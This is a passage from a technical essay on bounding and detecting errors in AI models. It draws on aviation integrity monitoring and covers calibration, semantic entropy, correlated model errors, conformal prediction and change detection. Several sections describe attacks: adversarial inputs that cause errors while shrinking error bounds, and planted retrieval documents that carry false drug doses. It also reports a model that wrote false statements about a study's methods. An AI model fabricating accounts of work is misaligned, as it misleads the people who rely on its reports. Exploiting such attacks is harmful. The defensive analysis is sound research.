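Someone whose question is refused often has no such arrangement. A doctor who gets no answer about a drug interaction can look it up or ring a pharmacist. A patient with the same question at three in the morning may have nobody to ask, and may take the drug anyway. In Chow's terms, the penalty for refusal, d, is much higher for the patient, so the same threshold can't be right for both, and the developer can't easily find out who is asking.

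The obvious fallback for many people is another AI model, and it may well be one that guesses. Suppose a careful system answers 60% of questions and gets 1% of those wrong. The user takes the other 40% to a second model, which answers everything. These are mostly the hard questions, and it gets 30% of them wrong. Overall, the user ends up with wrong answers to

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 30% = 12.6%

of the questions, and nearly all the errors come from the fallback. If the first system would also have got 30% of the hard questions wrong, its refusals have not reduced the number of errors at all. They have only warned the user which questions to be careful with, and the user may ignore the warning once another model has given a fluent answer. An aircraft's backup has to meet its own safety requirements, whereas nobody certifies what a person does after a chatbot declines to answer.

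Developers can avoid some of these drawbacks. A model with a search engine can look for the answer before it refuses, although the developer would then have to calibrate the model and search engine together. A system could also give the doubtful answer with a bound attached. A developer could sort answers into bands by score and calibrate an upper bound on the error rate for each, say 1%, 5% and 20%. An answer from the 20% band could be good enough for settling a bet but not for choosing a dose, just as a protection level too large for one kind of approach can be good enough for another. But users would then have to decide whether the bound is acceptable, with no published alert limit to compare it with.

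## Can a model's uncertainty reveal its own faults?

A refusal threshold works well only if its score separates right answers from wrong ones. Most scores come from the model's own probabilities, repeated answers or internal values. They are fairly good at catching errors that change from one attempt to the next, but much worse with a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

### The signals and how to compute them

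A language model assigns a probability to each token (word fragment) as it writes. The cheapest signal averages the logarithms of these over the whole answer:

u = −(1/T) Σ log pⱼ

Here T is the number of tokens, and pⱼ is the probability of token j given the ones before it. A high u means the model gave its own wording a low probability. But many wordings can express the same answer, so each one may have a modest probability even when the model would always name the same city.

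A developer can also ask the model for its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. This works with any model, including commercial ones whose token probabilities aren't available. In a variant called P(True), the developer shows the model its own answer and reads the probability it assigns to the word "True".

Another signal is how often the model's answers to the same question agree. The developer asks the question perhaps ten or fifty times, with some randomness in the output, and records the share of answers that match the most common one. This is easy with multiple-choice questions but harder with sentences, which can mean the same thing in different words.

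Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by measuring the spread over meanings. A program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If p(c) is the share of answers in group c, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Suppose a model is asked to name France's capital ten times and answers "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times and "France's capital Paris" three times. The entropy is 1.09 if each wording counts as a different answer, but 0 if answers are grouped by meaning, because all ten mean the same thing. If four of the ten had named Lyon instead, the entropy by meaning would be 0.67. The program can also group answers wrongly. It may treat "1 October 1998" and "1998" as different answers, because the first implies the second but not the reverse, and so report uncertainty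 where there is none.

An ensemble compares answers from several models instead of several answers from one model. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) to predict whether the answer is right. Training a probe requires access to those activations and a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

Researchers usually compare uncertainty signals by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. On models from 2023, Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy and about 0.69 for an entropy based on wording, for P(True) and for a probe-like method.

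Later work has mostly found that agreement among answers is still a better guide than stated confidence for mid-sized models. On 2,000 questions about tables, *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports a score of 0.52 for the stated confidence of Llama-3.3-70B, hardly better than chance, and 0.75 for agreement among five answers. Models trained to reason at length are better at stating their confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the correlation between stated confidence and the chance of being right averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models, including GPT-o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 0.48 for the other models.

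### Why calibrated probabilities are not a bound

A model's probabilities are calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with probability p, a share p are right. Answers at 70% should be right 70% of the time. (This has nothing to do with the calibration sets of conformal prediction.)

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers at 99% confidence, and 9,900 of them are right. Its confidence is then perfectly calibrated. But suppose 150 of the questions were about drug doses for children, and 90 of the 100 errors were among them:

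| Topic | Answers at 99% | Wrong | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's doses | 150 | 90 | 40% |
| Everything else | 9,850 | 10 | 99.9% |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 99% |

Someone asking about a dose sees 99% confidence but faces a 60% chance of a wrong answer, which is again the difference between average and specific risk. Calibrated confidence also puts no limit on the size of the error, so the wrong doses could be off by 5% or by a factor of ten.

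A calibrated model's confidence can still be useless for deciding when to refuse. A model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every answer is calibrated, but no confidence threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

The usual summary figure is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by stated confidence. The gap varies a good deal by topic. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found a gap of 48 percentage points for GPT-5.4 on logic problems and a smaller one on trivia. Working through a problem doesn't always narrow the gap. On logic, Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap was 34 points before it solved the problem and 47 afterwards.

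A small average gap can also hide a large one in a single band. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports average gaps of 12 points for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 on proof tasks, but gaps of 50 and 75 points in their worst bands.

A different measure, the Brier score, is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. On a four-option question, guessing at random and stating 25% scores 0.1875 on average. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 200 questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access. Five models did worse than random guessing with a stated 25%, and the fairly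 new Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst at 0.367.

Even strong models differ in whether a confidence threshold can filter out their wrong answers. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six leading models a folder of financial documents and 41 questions, with three attempts at each. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave at least 90% confidence for all 123 answers, so a 90% threshold would have removed none of them. Its confidence averaged 98%, but 83% of its answers were right. Fable 5's confidence varied more, and answers in its highest confidence band averaged 94% confidence and were right 95% of the time. The test is small, and Sánchez's audit found that the grading program had marked some correct answers wrong, so the real gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence and accuracy may be smaller.

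### Agreement compared with RAIM's residual

Disagreement between answers resembles the residual in RAIM, which grows when surplus measurements don't fit a single position. A model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may answer KRAS G12C on one attempt, which is right, and KRAS G12D on the next. The developer can raise an alarm about the conflict without knowing which answer is correct. Farquhar and colleagues call errors of this kind confabulations, and claim to detect only these. Their method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception from its training data. The model's answers then agree with each other, as the readings of the five height instruments do when all are 10 metres too high.

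Repeated answers are a weaker check than surplus satellites in two ways. First, satellites have separate clocks, whereas all the answers come from one network, so asking again is closer to reading a single instrument ten times. Second, a RAIM designer can calculate how large a position error could go undetected when the residual is small, but nobody can calculate how wrong an answer might be when ten samples agree.

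Models often repeat the same wrong answer to hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used data from 53 graduate students, who had each put questions to OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models 50 times. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of gpt-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases. The agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The model's error rate over all the questions was 52%, so keeping only the answers it repeated most often reduced errors only slightly.

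A smaller check on 48 questions gave mixed results for newer models:

| Model | Wrong on all questions | Wrong when at least 80% of answers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 52% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42% | 36% |

Agreement was quite useful for Sonnet and much less so for Opus, which repeated itself more. For gpt-4.1, 28% of the questions produced a confident wrong answer for every student who tried them. Ding acknowledges that some of those may be mistakes in the answer key, but more repetition would not have exposed the rest.

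Changing a question in a way that shouldn't affect the answer can expose some of a model's faults. When Ding shuffled the order of the options, the most common answer from the smaller model, gpt-4.1-mini, stayed the same for only 35% of questions, and the model's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%. Part of the agreement among its earlier answers had come from a preference for certain letters.

### Entropy and a correctness probe

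*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* examines how these consistent errors affect a system that refuses to answer when its uncertainty is high. The researchers tested four small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on general knowledge (TriviaQA) and two sets of medical and biological questions. They used 1,000 questions from each set, and for each question a model gave one answer to be graded and ten more for computing semantic entropy.

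With Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, many answers had zero entropy, and some of them were wrong. This limits how far a stricter entropy threshold can lower the error rate. If 40% of questions get zero entropy and a tenth of those answers are wrong, the strictest threshold keeps only that 40%, so the system can't get its error rate on the questions it answers below 10%. Drawing more samples would help only a little. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 95% of the time, ten samples will all agree on it about 60% of the time.

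The proposed remedy is to add a probe trained to predict correctness from the model's activations just before it starts to answer. A second small classifier combines the probe's output with the entropy. In the Qwen case, the probe gave different scores to answers that all had zero entropy, and often rated the wrong ones as riskier. The AUROC figures for TriviaQA were:

| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe | Both |
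|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

The combination did better for two models and worse for the other two. Over all three question sets, it beat semantic entropy alone in only 5 of 12 cases. The benefit was clearer for the token-probability signal, which takes less compute and which the combination improved in 10 of 12 cases. Each test set had 150 questions, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

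AUROC also averages over all thresholds, while a safety requirement concerns only the strictest ones. The study therefore set thresholds for target error rates from 5% to 30% and measured how far the real rates were from the targets. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the average gap was 21 percentage points with semantic entropy and 6 with the combination. For Qwen on the biology questions, the combination raised the average gap from 20 points to 39. The title's claim seems right, since zero entropy doesn't mean a correct answer, but the case for this combination is weaker. A developer would have to test it on the model and questions they plan to use.

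Combining signals is an older idea for image and data classifiers. *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) describes a wrapper that computes many uncertainty measures and rejects the output if they suggest it is wrong. This is meant to turn wrong outputs into missing ones, which the rest of a system can handle more easily. Across 35 datasets, the wrapper rejected a significant portion of the wrong outputs, and in some cases all of them.

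### How often different models make the same mistake

Asking a different company's model is a better test than asking the same one again, but by less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

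The pattern has continued in newer models. Ding found that gpt-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 science questions and gave the same wrong answer to 10 of those 14. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models of the GPT-4o generation. For human forecasters, the usual range is 0.1 to 0.3.

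There is a simple formula for what correlation does to a panel. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured φ = 0.39 for nine models from seven families that were judging whether one sentence follows from another. That makes the nine worth 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. When they agreed unanimously they were right 90.9% of the time. The correct labels came from a majority of 100 people, and some items were quite ambiguous, so a few of these "errors" are arguable.

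Choosing models from different families has a small effect because accuracy matters as well as correlation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the probability that two checkers both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, the result is 0.5% if the errors are independent and 5% if the better checker's errors are all shared. In tests on 15 open models, pairing different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type it rose slightly. Reading activations instead of written answers also reduced joint errors, from 13.3% to 9.1%, because the probes were more accurate. Their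 errors were just as correlated.

### Three checkers that each miss 1%

Suppose a developer uses three checkers, and each misses 1% of a model's errors. If their misses are independent, the share of errors that gets past all three is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶

or one in a million. If half of each checker's misses are common to all three, they jointly miss 0.5% of errors, plus a negligible number by coincidence. That is one in 200, which is 5,000 times worse.

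| Share of each checker's misses common to all three | Errors that all three miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 |

If the model is wrong on one question in a hundred, the independent checkers let through one wrong answer per 100 million questions, a tenth of the budget of 10⁻⁷. The half-correlated checkers let through one per 20,000, which is 500 times the budget. Adding a fourth checker with the same blind spot would barely lower that rate.

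The developer could detect this much overlap quite easily, because about five of 1,000 known errors would get past all three in a test. If none did, the rate of shared misses could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, which is 3,000 times the rate expected if the three were independent. Butler and Finelli's objection to multiple versions of a program applies here unchanged.

Measuring how often each pair of checkers misses the same errors isn't enough either, because the same pairwise figures can fit different rates of errors that escape every checker. Suppose three checkers each miss 1% of errors, and each pair has 0.5% in common. If all three pairs share the same misses, 0.5% of errors escape every checker. If each pair shares a different 0.5%, the third checker always catches what the other two both miss, so none escape. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*,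 proves this in general and shows that it matters in practice. Sixty-seven models all gave wrong answers to the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted about 2%. Seventeen cases are few, but even the low end of Chen's 95% interval, 3%, is above that prediction.

### Checks that don't depend on the same model

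Logic can reveal some shared errors without labeled answers or any other outside source of truth. Gorbett and colleagues give a model two opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both has made an error. If two models both accept both claims, they have certainly made the same error. The rate at which this happens is a guaranteed minimum for their rate of shared errors.

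It is only a minimum, however. In one worked example, two models both accept the false claim in 10 pairs out of 100, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. The check finds those 6. In the other 4, they accept the false claim and reject the true one. These answers look the same as correct ones, just as a consistent set of false satellite signals looks the same as a true set. A model trained to be consistent would make mostly errors of this kind, so the check would find few of its errors.

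Gorbett and colleagues trained a separate verifier on both models' activations to pick out false claims among those that both models had accepted. It reached an AUROC of 0.82 on the kinds of data it was trained on, but on new datasets the methods they tried fell to between 0.64 and 0.66. So, like a calibration set, this sort of verifier works best on cases similar to those already labelled.

Documents and tools bring in information that the model didn't produce. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that reliability has to come from better models or from grounding (having the model answer from source texts) rather than from consensus. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends retrieval from approved sources for a similar reason, and points out that a system can refuse more safely when no source supports an answer.

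Models still make many errors when they have the documents at hand. In Sánchez's test, the models could search the files and run programs. They got 83% to 89% of answers right when the folder held only relevant documents, and 68% to 81% when it also held irrelevant ones. The test doesn't show how many errors the documents prevented, because every model had documents. The scores are also somewhat too low because the grading program was strict.

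Sánchez argues for a narrower check, in which each claim comes with the exact place in a document that supports it and someone other than the model looks it up. The evidence is a single incident in which Fable 5, while helping to prepare the paper, produced accurate tables of results and three false statements about how the study worked, all in the same tone. Sánchez found the errors by reading the files. This worked because the files didn't depend on the model, much as a surveyed antenna doesn't depend on the satellites it monitors.

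An independent checker can be useful without being very accurate. Adding a checker that misses 10% of errors to the three half-correlated ones cuts the share of errors that escapes from one in 200 to one in 2,000, provided its misses are unrelated to theirs. But that independence is easy to lose. An inertial system that uses GPS to correct its drift can take on a spoofer's false position, and a search engine can confirm the error it was supposed to catch if it returns pages that repeat a misconception or that a similar model wrote.

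## Do the guarantees survive attack and changing conditions, and how soon would a failure show?

Conformal bounds and refusal thresholds are set using past cases with known answers, and they hold only for new cases of the same kind. The cases a deployed AI service receives usually change before long, and some users may look for inputs that make it fail. When a bound stops holding, somebody has to notice and warn the people relying on it.

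### When new cases differ from old ones

In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) lists reasons why exchangeability is hard to justify once a language model is in use. Users adapt their questions to earlier answers, retrieved documents change, tool results enter later prompts, and developers update the model.

A change in the mix of cases can be enough to break the guarantee. In the earlier example of 90% coverage, the prediction sets missed the right answer for 1% of easy images and 91% of hard ones. If hard images go from a tenth of the total to half, the overall miss rate rises from 10% to 46%, even though the network does no worse on either kind.

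New topics have a similar effect. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, calibrated on multiple-choice questions from one subject and tested on another, using all 272 such pairs of 17 subjects. They tested 16 open models with a coverage target of 90%. Coverage fell well below the target on some pairs for every model, and several models missed it on more than half of the pairs.

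An updated model needs a new threshold. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, replaced the model in a question-answering system with a weaker one. Against a target of 10%, the miss rate was 9.9% on average when they calibrated the new model on fresh questions, and 16.4% when they used a threshold computed from the old model's scores. But each recalibration is another chance of getting a wrong bound. If each of 100 independent calibrations has a 5% chance of giving a wrong bound, the chance that at least one is wrong is over 99%, so the developer has to divide the 5% among them.

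Coverage can even fail when the model and the questions stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, changed only two settings. One was temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its top choices. The other was quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. They averaged the results over eight small models, again with a target of 90%:

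| Test | Same settings for calibration and use | Different settings, average | Different settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

Temperature does this by changing the scores. Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, the right answer is one of the 20% options, and the set includes every option above 15%. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to 82%, 9% and 9%. The right answer drops out of the set, though the model still ranks the options in the same order. Some mismatches made coverage too high instead, and Doula and Mühlhäuser found no simple rule for predicting which would happen.

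When cases shift, coverage can fall by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. If the distance is 0.02, a 10% miss rate can rise to at most 12%. *C-GRPO* (2026) uses a limit of this kind to compute a minimum coverage for a model calibrated on school mathematics, and reports that coverage on harder tests stayed well above that minimum. The limit offers little protection at aviation's risk levels, because a new kind of case that makes up only one in a million could raise a risk of 10⁻⁷ elevenfold.

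### Repairs and what they assume

If the developer knows how the inputs have changed, weighted conformal prediction can correct for it. Lin and colleagues credit the method to Tibshirani and others (2019). Each calibration case gets the weight

r(x) = (probability of x among new cases) / (probability of x among calibration cases)

For a 90% target, the threshold is set so that 90% of the total weight lies on scores at or below it. The total includes the weight of the new case, whose score is treated as infinite.

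Suppose the calibration set has 900 day images and 100 night images, and half of the new images are taken at night. Each day image has a weight of 0.56 and each night image a weight of 5, so the 100 night images carry half the total weight. The unequal weights make the threshold less precise. By the usual formula, (Σr)²/Σr², where r is an image's weight, the 1,000 weighted images are equivalent to only about 360 equally weighted ones.

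The method assumes that the right answer to a given input has not changed and that every kind of new case also occurs in the calibration set. Weighting cannot help with night images if the developer never collected any. The method also needs the ratio r(x), which is very hard to estimate for prompts because so many are possible. Lin and colleagues turn each prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, then train a classifier to distinguish old prompts from new ones and derive the weights from its output. They also limit the new case's weight, because too large a weight could force every possible answer into the set.

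This raised the median coverage of all 16 models and made the sets modestly larger. But the guarantee becomes 90% minus a gap, which depends on the scores of the right answers to the new prompts, and nobody has those answers. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) deals with changes in the mix of groups, and its guarantee similarly depends on how well a classifier recognises those groups.

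To handle changed settings, Doula and Mühlhäuser calibrate separately under each of twelve combinations of settings and use the largest threshold. Coverage then holds for all twelve, but the prediction sets are larger. The bound gives no guarantee for a combination that isn't on the list, just as a satellite navigation bound gives none for a fault that isn't on its list.

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, needs no model of the change. It needs feedback instead. After each case the system learns the right answer and adjusts the failure rate it aims for:

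αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the long-run target, αₜ is the rate used for case t, errₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the step size. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.009, which enlarges the sets, and each success raises it by 0.001. Nine successes cancel one miss, so the system settles at one miss in ten.

The proof doesn't use probability. If αₜ falls below zero, the set contains every answer and can't miss, and if αₜ rises above one, the set is empty and must miss. This keeps αₜ within a fixed range, and so also the running total of (α − errₜ). The average of (α − errₜ) therefore shrinks towards zero as the number of cases grows. Starting from αₜ = 0.1, the miss rate over 10,000 cases must be within about 0.9 percentage points of 10%, even if an adversary chose every case.

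That is a strong result about the average, but it doesn't guarantee anything about any one output. All the misses could come at dusk, for example. The method also works badly at very low risk targets. With a target of 10⁻⁷, a single miss would make the system return every possible answer for roughly the next ten million cases. The adjustment can also hide a problem, because the miss rate looks steady while the sets grow. Dubey and Huo warn that the output of such a system doesn't reveal a harmful shift, so an operator should also watch the size of the sets.

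The third repair, for attacks, aims to keep the coverage guarantee for any change to the input up to a fixed size ε (*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, 2025). *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) shows that image changes too small for a person to notice can cut coverage drastically. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes a 2022 defence by Gendler and others, and later work to make its prediction sets smaller.

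To do this, the system works out the lowest score each answer could have had on any input within ε of the one it received, and includes the answer if that score is within the threshold. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) explains that, because the original input is within ε of the altered one, the set for the altered input contains everything in the ordinary set for the original. This makes the sets larger. If the ordinary radius around a runway corner is 2.4 pixels, and no permitted change can move the predicted corner by more than 3 pixels, a radius of 5.4 pixels is enough. With an alert limit of 3 pixels, the output would then be unavailable even when nobody is attacking.

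| Method | Main assumption | Promise for a single output, with a 90% target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | The new case is exchangeable with the old ones | 90% coverage, averaged over cases |
| Weighted | The change in inputs is known, and right answers are unchanged | 90% coverage, averaged over the new mix |
| Adaptive | The right answer arrives after each case | None; only the long-run share of misses is controlled |
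| Adversarially robust | No attack is larger than ε | 90% coverage, averaged over cases, during an attack |

### A wrong answer with a reassuring bound

An attack on a neural network can cause an error and shrink the error bound at the same time, as a forged SBAS message can. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) describe adversarial inputs as inputs deliberately modified to make a model fail with high confidence. They think such inputs are likely to fool general-purpose monitors.

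Suppose a network that locates runway corners has an error bound of 2.5 times its own uncertainty estimate, σ. An altered image moves the predicted corner by 50 pixels and halves σ from 1 pixel to 0.5. The bound then shrinks from 2.5 pixels to 1.25, and the system reports that the output is available. This happens even though the calibration was done correctly, because the calibration set contained no images like this one.

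In a language model, one document can affect both the answer and the score. If a retrieved web page gives a false drug dose, the model may repeat the dose and state high confidence in it. Asking ten times doesn't help detect the error, because all ten answers depend on the same page.

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested how well a conformal filter removes false claims from answers based on retrieved documents. The study replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones written by a model. As the share of false claims rose, the accuracy of the filtered answers fell sharply, to below the promised level. Adding similar false claims to the calibration set restored accuracy only if there were enough of them. With 10% false claims in calibration and 25% in use, accuracy was still far too low. With 25% in both, it met the target, but the filter left many more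 answers empty. The filter's scores were too poor at separating true claims from false ones, and as *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out, a stricter threshold can't fix an unreliable score.

Robust conformal prediction doesn't fill this gap for text, because it needs a limit on the size of the attack and text has no natural one. Images have a fairly natural limit, a barely visible change to each pixel, because the picture would still show the same runway and the right answer would stay the same. In text, a limit on the number of changed characters would allow some harmful edits, such as adding "not" to reverse a sentence, and forbid many harmless ones, such as a paraphrase that changes every word but keeps the meaning. An attacker may also be able to add whole pages to a document. A limit on the change in meaning would be more sensible,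 but a program would have to measure that change, and an attacker could try to fool the program.

An attacker can also succeed without altering any inputs. A system with 90% coverage fails on some ordinary cases, and a user who can ask anything can keep asking until they find one. The robust guarantee covers altered versions of randomly drawn cases, so it doesn't apply when an attacker chooses the cases.

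Checking the provenance of inputs, meaning where they come from, can remove some threats. If a developer restricts retrieval to approved publishers and rejects any document without a valid signature, an outsider can't slip a forged page into the collection. But as in satellite navigation, a signature proves only who issued the document and that nobody has altered it since. The publisher may be wrong, a withdrawn guideline still carries its old signature, and a search can return a genuine document about the wrong drug. Provenance also helps little when the attacker is the user, who is allowed to type prompts.

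Authenticating the system's own parts may be more useful. The operator can require each component to prove which model, settings and document collection it is running, and withdraw the error bound if any differs from the calibrated version. Dubey and Huo simulated unapproved changes to parts of a system, and their statistical monitor detected 57% of the harmful ones. When each component had to prove its state, the share of later questions with a miss rate above the certified limit fell from 29.8% to 0.4%.

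### How late can a warning be?

The time to alert in aviation depends on how soon an aircraft could get into danger. For an AI output, it depends on how soon somebody acts on it. A warning can come at four points:

- Before display. The system checks the whole answer while the user waits, so a wrong statement it catches never reaches anyone.
- During generation. The user reads the text as it appears, and the system flags a statement or stops.
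- Before an action takes effect. A bank could hold a payment that an AI system has ordered for an hour, which gives the checker an hour to object.
- After the fact. The developer sends a correction, which is useful only if it reaches the user before the user has relied on the answer.

Speed is no longer the main obstacle to checking answers before they are displayed. In *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026), a second model processes the retrieved documents, the question and the finished answer, and a probe on that model's internal values estimates whether the answer contains anything the documents don't support. This takes about 60 to 200 milliseconds and works even if outsiders can't access the internals of the model that produced the answer. On 2,700 answers from six models, the probe had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89, or 0.92 when combined with another detector. Asking the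 same second models directly whether the answer was supported gave an AUROC of 0.73 at best.

About 35% of those answers contained something unsupported. On two models whose rate of unsupported answers was near 10%, the classifier did much worse at its standard threshold, so it too would need recalibrating for a more reliable model. It also can't detect a false statement that the documents support, such as one from a document planted by an attacker.

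*SecReason* (2026) intervenes a little earlier. It scans the code a model drafts while reasoning and, if it finds a security flaw, inserts a warning so that the model can repair the code before delivering it.

### Catching an error as the words appear

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. For Llama-3.3-70B, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of real items, it caught about 72% of invented ones. In an answer with 50 real names and 5 invented ones, it would flag about five real names and three or four invented ones.

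Another AI model with web search produced the labels, and a human checker agreed with them in 84% of 50 cases, so the measured figures are uncertain. The probes are also designed to detect invented items, not false statements about real ones, such as crediting a real discovery to the wrong real scientist.

Obeso and colleagues also tried making the model stop and decline to answer as soon as a score passed a threshold. Without this rule, the model attempted about 80% of a set of hard factual questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping improved its accuracy, but cutting errors meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. The researchers call this impractical for real use.

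Delay is separate from accuracy. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) reports an alarm within about 1.2 tokens of the start of a factual error. Its detector found 68% of the wrong items, and 72% of its flags were right. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measured delay while allowing one false alarm per 100 tokens of supported text. The better detectors took 11 to 13 tokens to react to the errors they caught, but they caught fewer than a third. If each miss is counted as lasting until the end of the answer, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens, about half a typical answer.

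Even that allowance is generous, because a typical answer in the test had about 120 tokens, so it would get roughly one false alarm. The average unsupported passage was 11 tokens long, so the warning would often arrive as the passage ended.

I worry less about the 11-token delay than about the misses. Eleven tokens are eight or nine words, and a model usually writes faster than people read, so the flag could appear before the reader reaches the passage. A voice assistant would have less time. But these detectors would leave most unsupported passages unflagged, and a reader may well take the absence of a flag as approval.

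### When the whole service gets worse

*Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) distinguishes a single wrong prediction from a failure that persists. A well-designed industrial system should survive a single wrong prediction, because no component can cause a disaster alone. A persistent failure gives other things time to go wrong. A bad update to an AI service is a persistent failure, and if it raises the error rate from 1% to 5%, checking one answer can't reveal the increase.

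To detect the rise, the operator has to check a sample of answers and keep a running score. Looking at the error rate every day and reacting whenever it seems high would cause false alarms sooner or later, because each look is another chance to be unlucky. Sequential tests allow for repeated looks. The classic one is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which Page introduced in 1954:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln(p₁(xₜ)/p₀(xₜ)))

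Here p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of the latest result xₜ before and after the change. For a rise from 1% to 5%, a wrong answer adds ln(0.05/0.01) = 1.61, and a right one subtracts 0.041. While the service is healthy, the score drifts down and the floor at zero stops it from building up credit. After the change, it rises by an average of

0.05 × 1.61 − 0.95 × 0.041 ≈ 0.0413

per check. Setting the alarm at ln(10,000) = 9.21 ensures that false alarms come no more than once per 10,000 checks on average. The expected delay is then about

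9.21 / 0.0413 ≈ 223 checks

This threshold is conservative, and an operator who tuned it by simulation could cut the delay by perhaps half. But if the operator checks only one answer in a hundred, the service gives about 22,300 answers in the time it takes to make 223 checks. At the new error rate, about 1,100 of those answers are wrong, some 900 more than if nothing had changed. A service that gives a million answers a day would give that many in 32 minutes, while one that gives a thousand a day would take over three weeks.

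Smaller changes take much longer to detect. A rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,350 checks to detect with the same threshold. If the error rate rose from one in ten million to one in a million, the operator would wait an average of a million checks to see the first error.

*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies the same test within a single prompt, using the model's uncertainty about each successive token. The test raises an alarm if the uncertainty stays high, which can reveal text an attacker has added.

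### Late and missing answers

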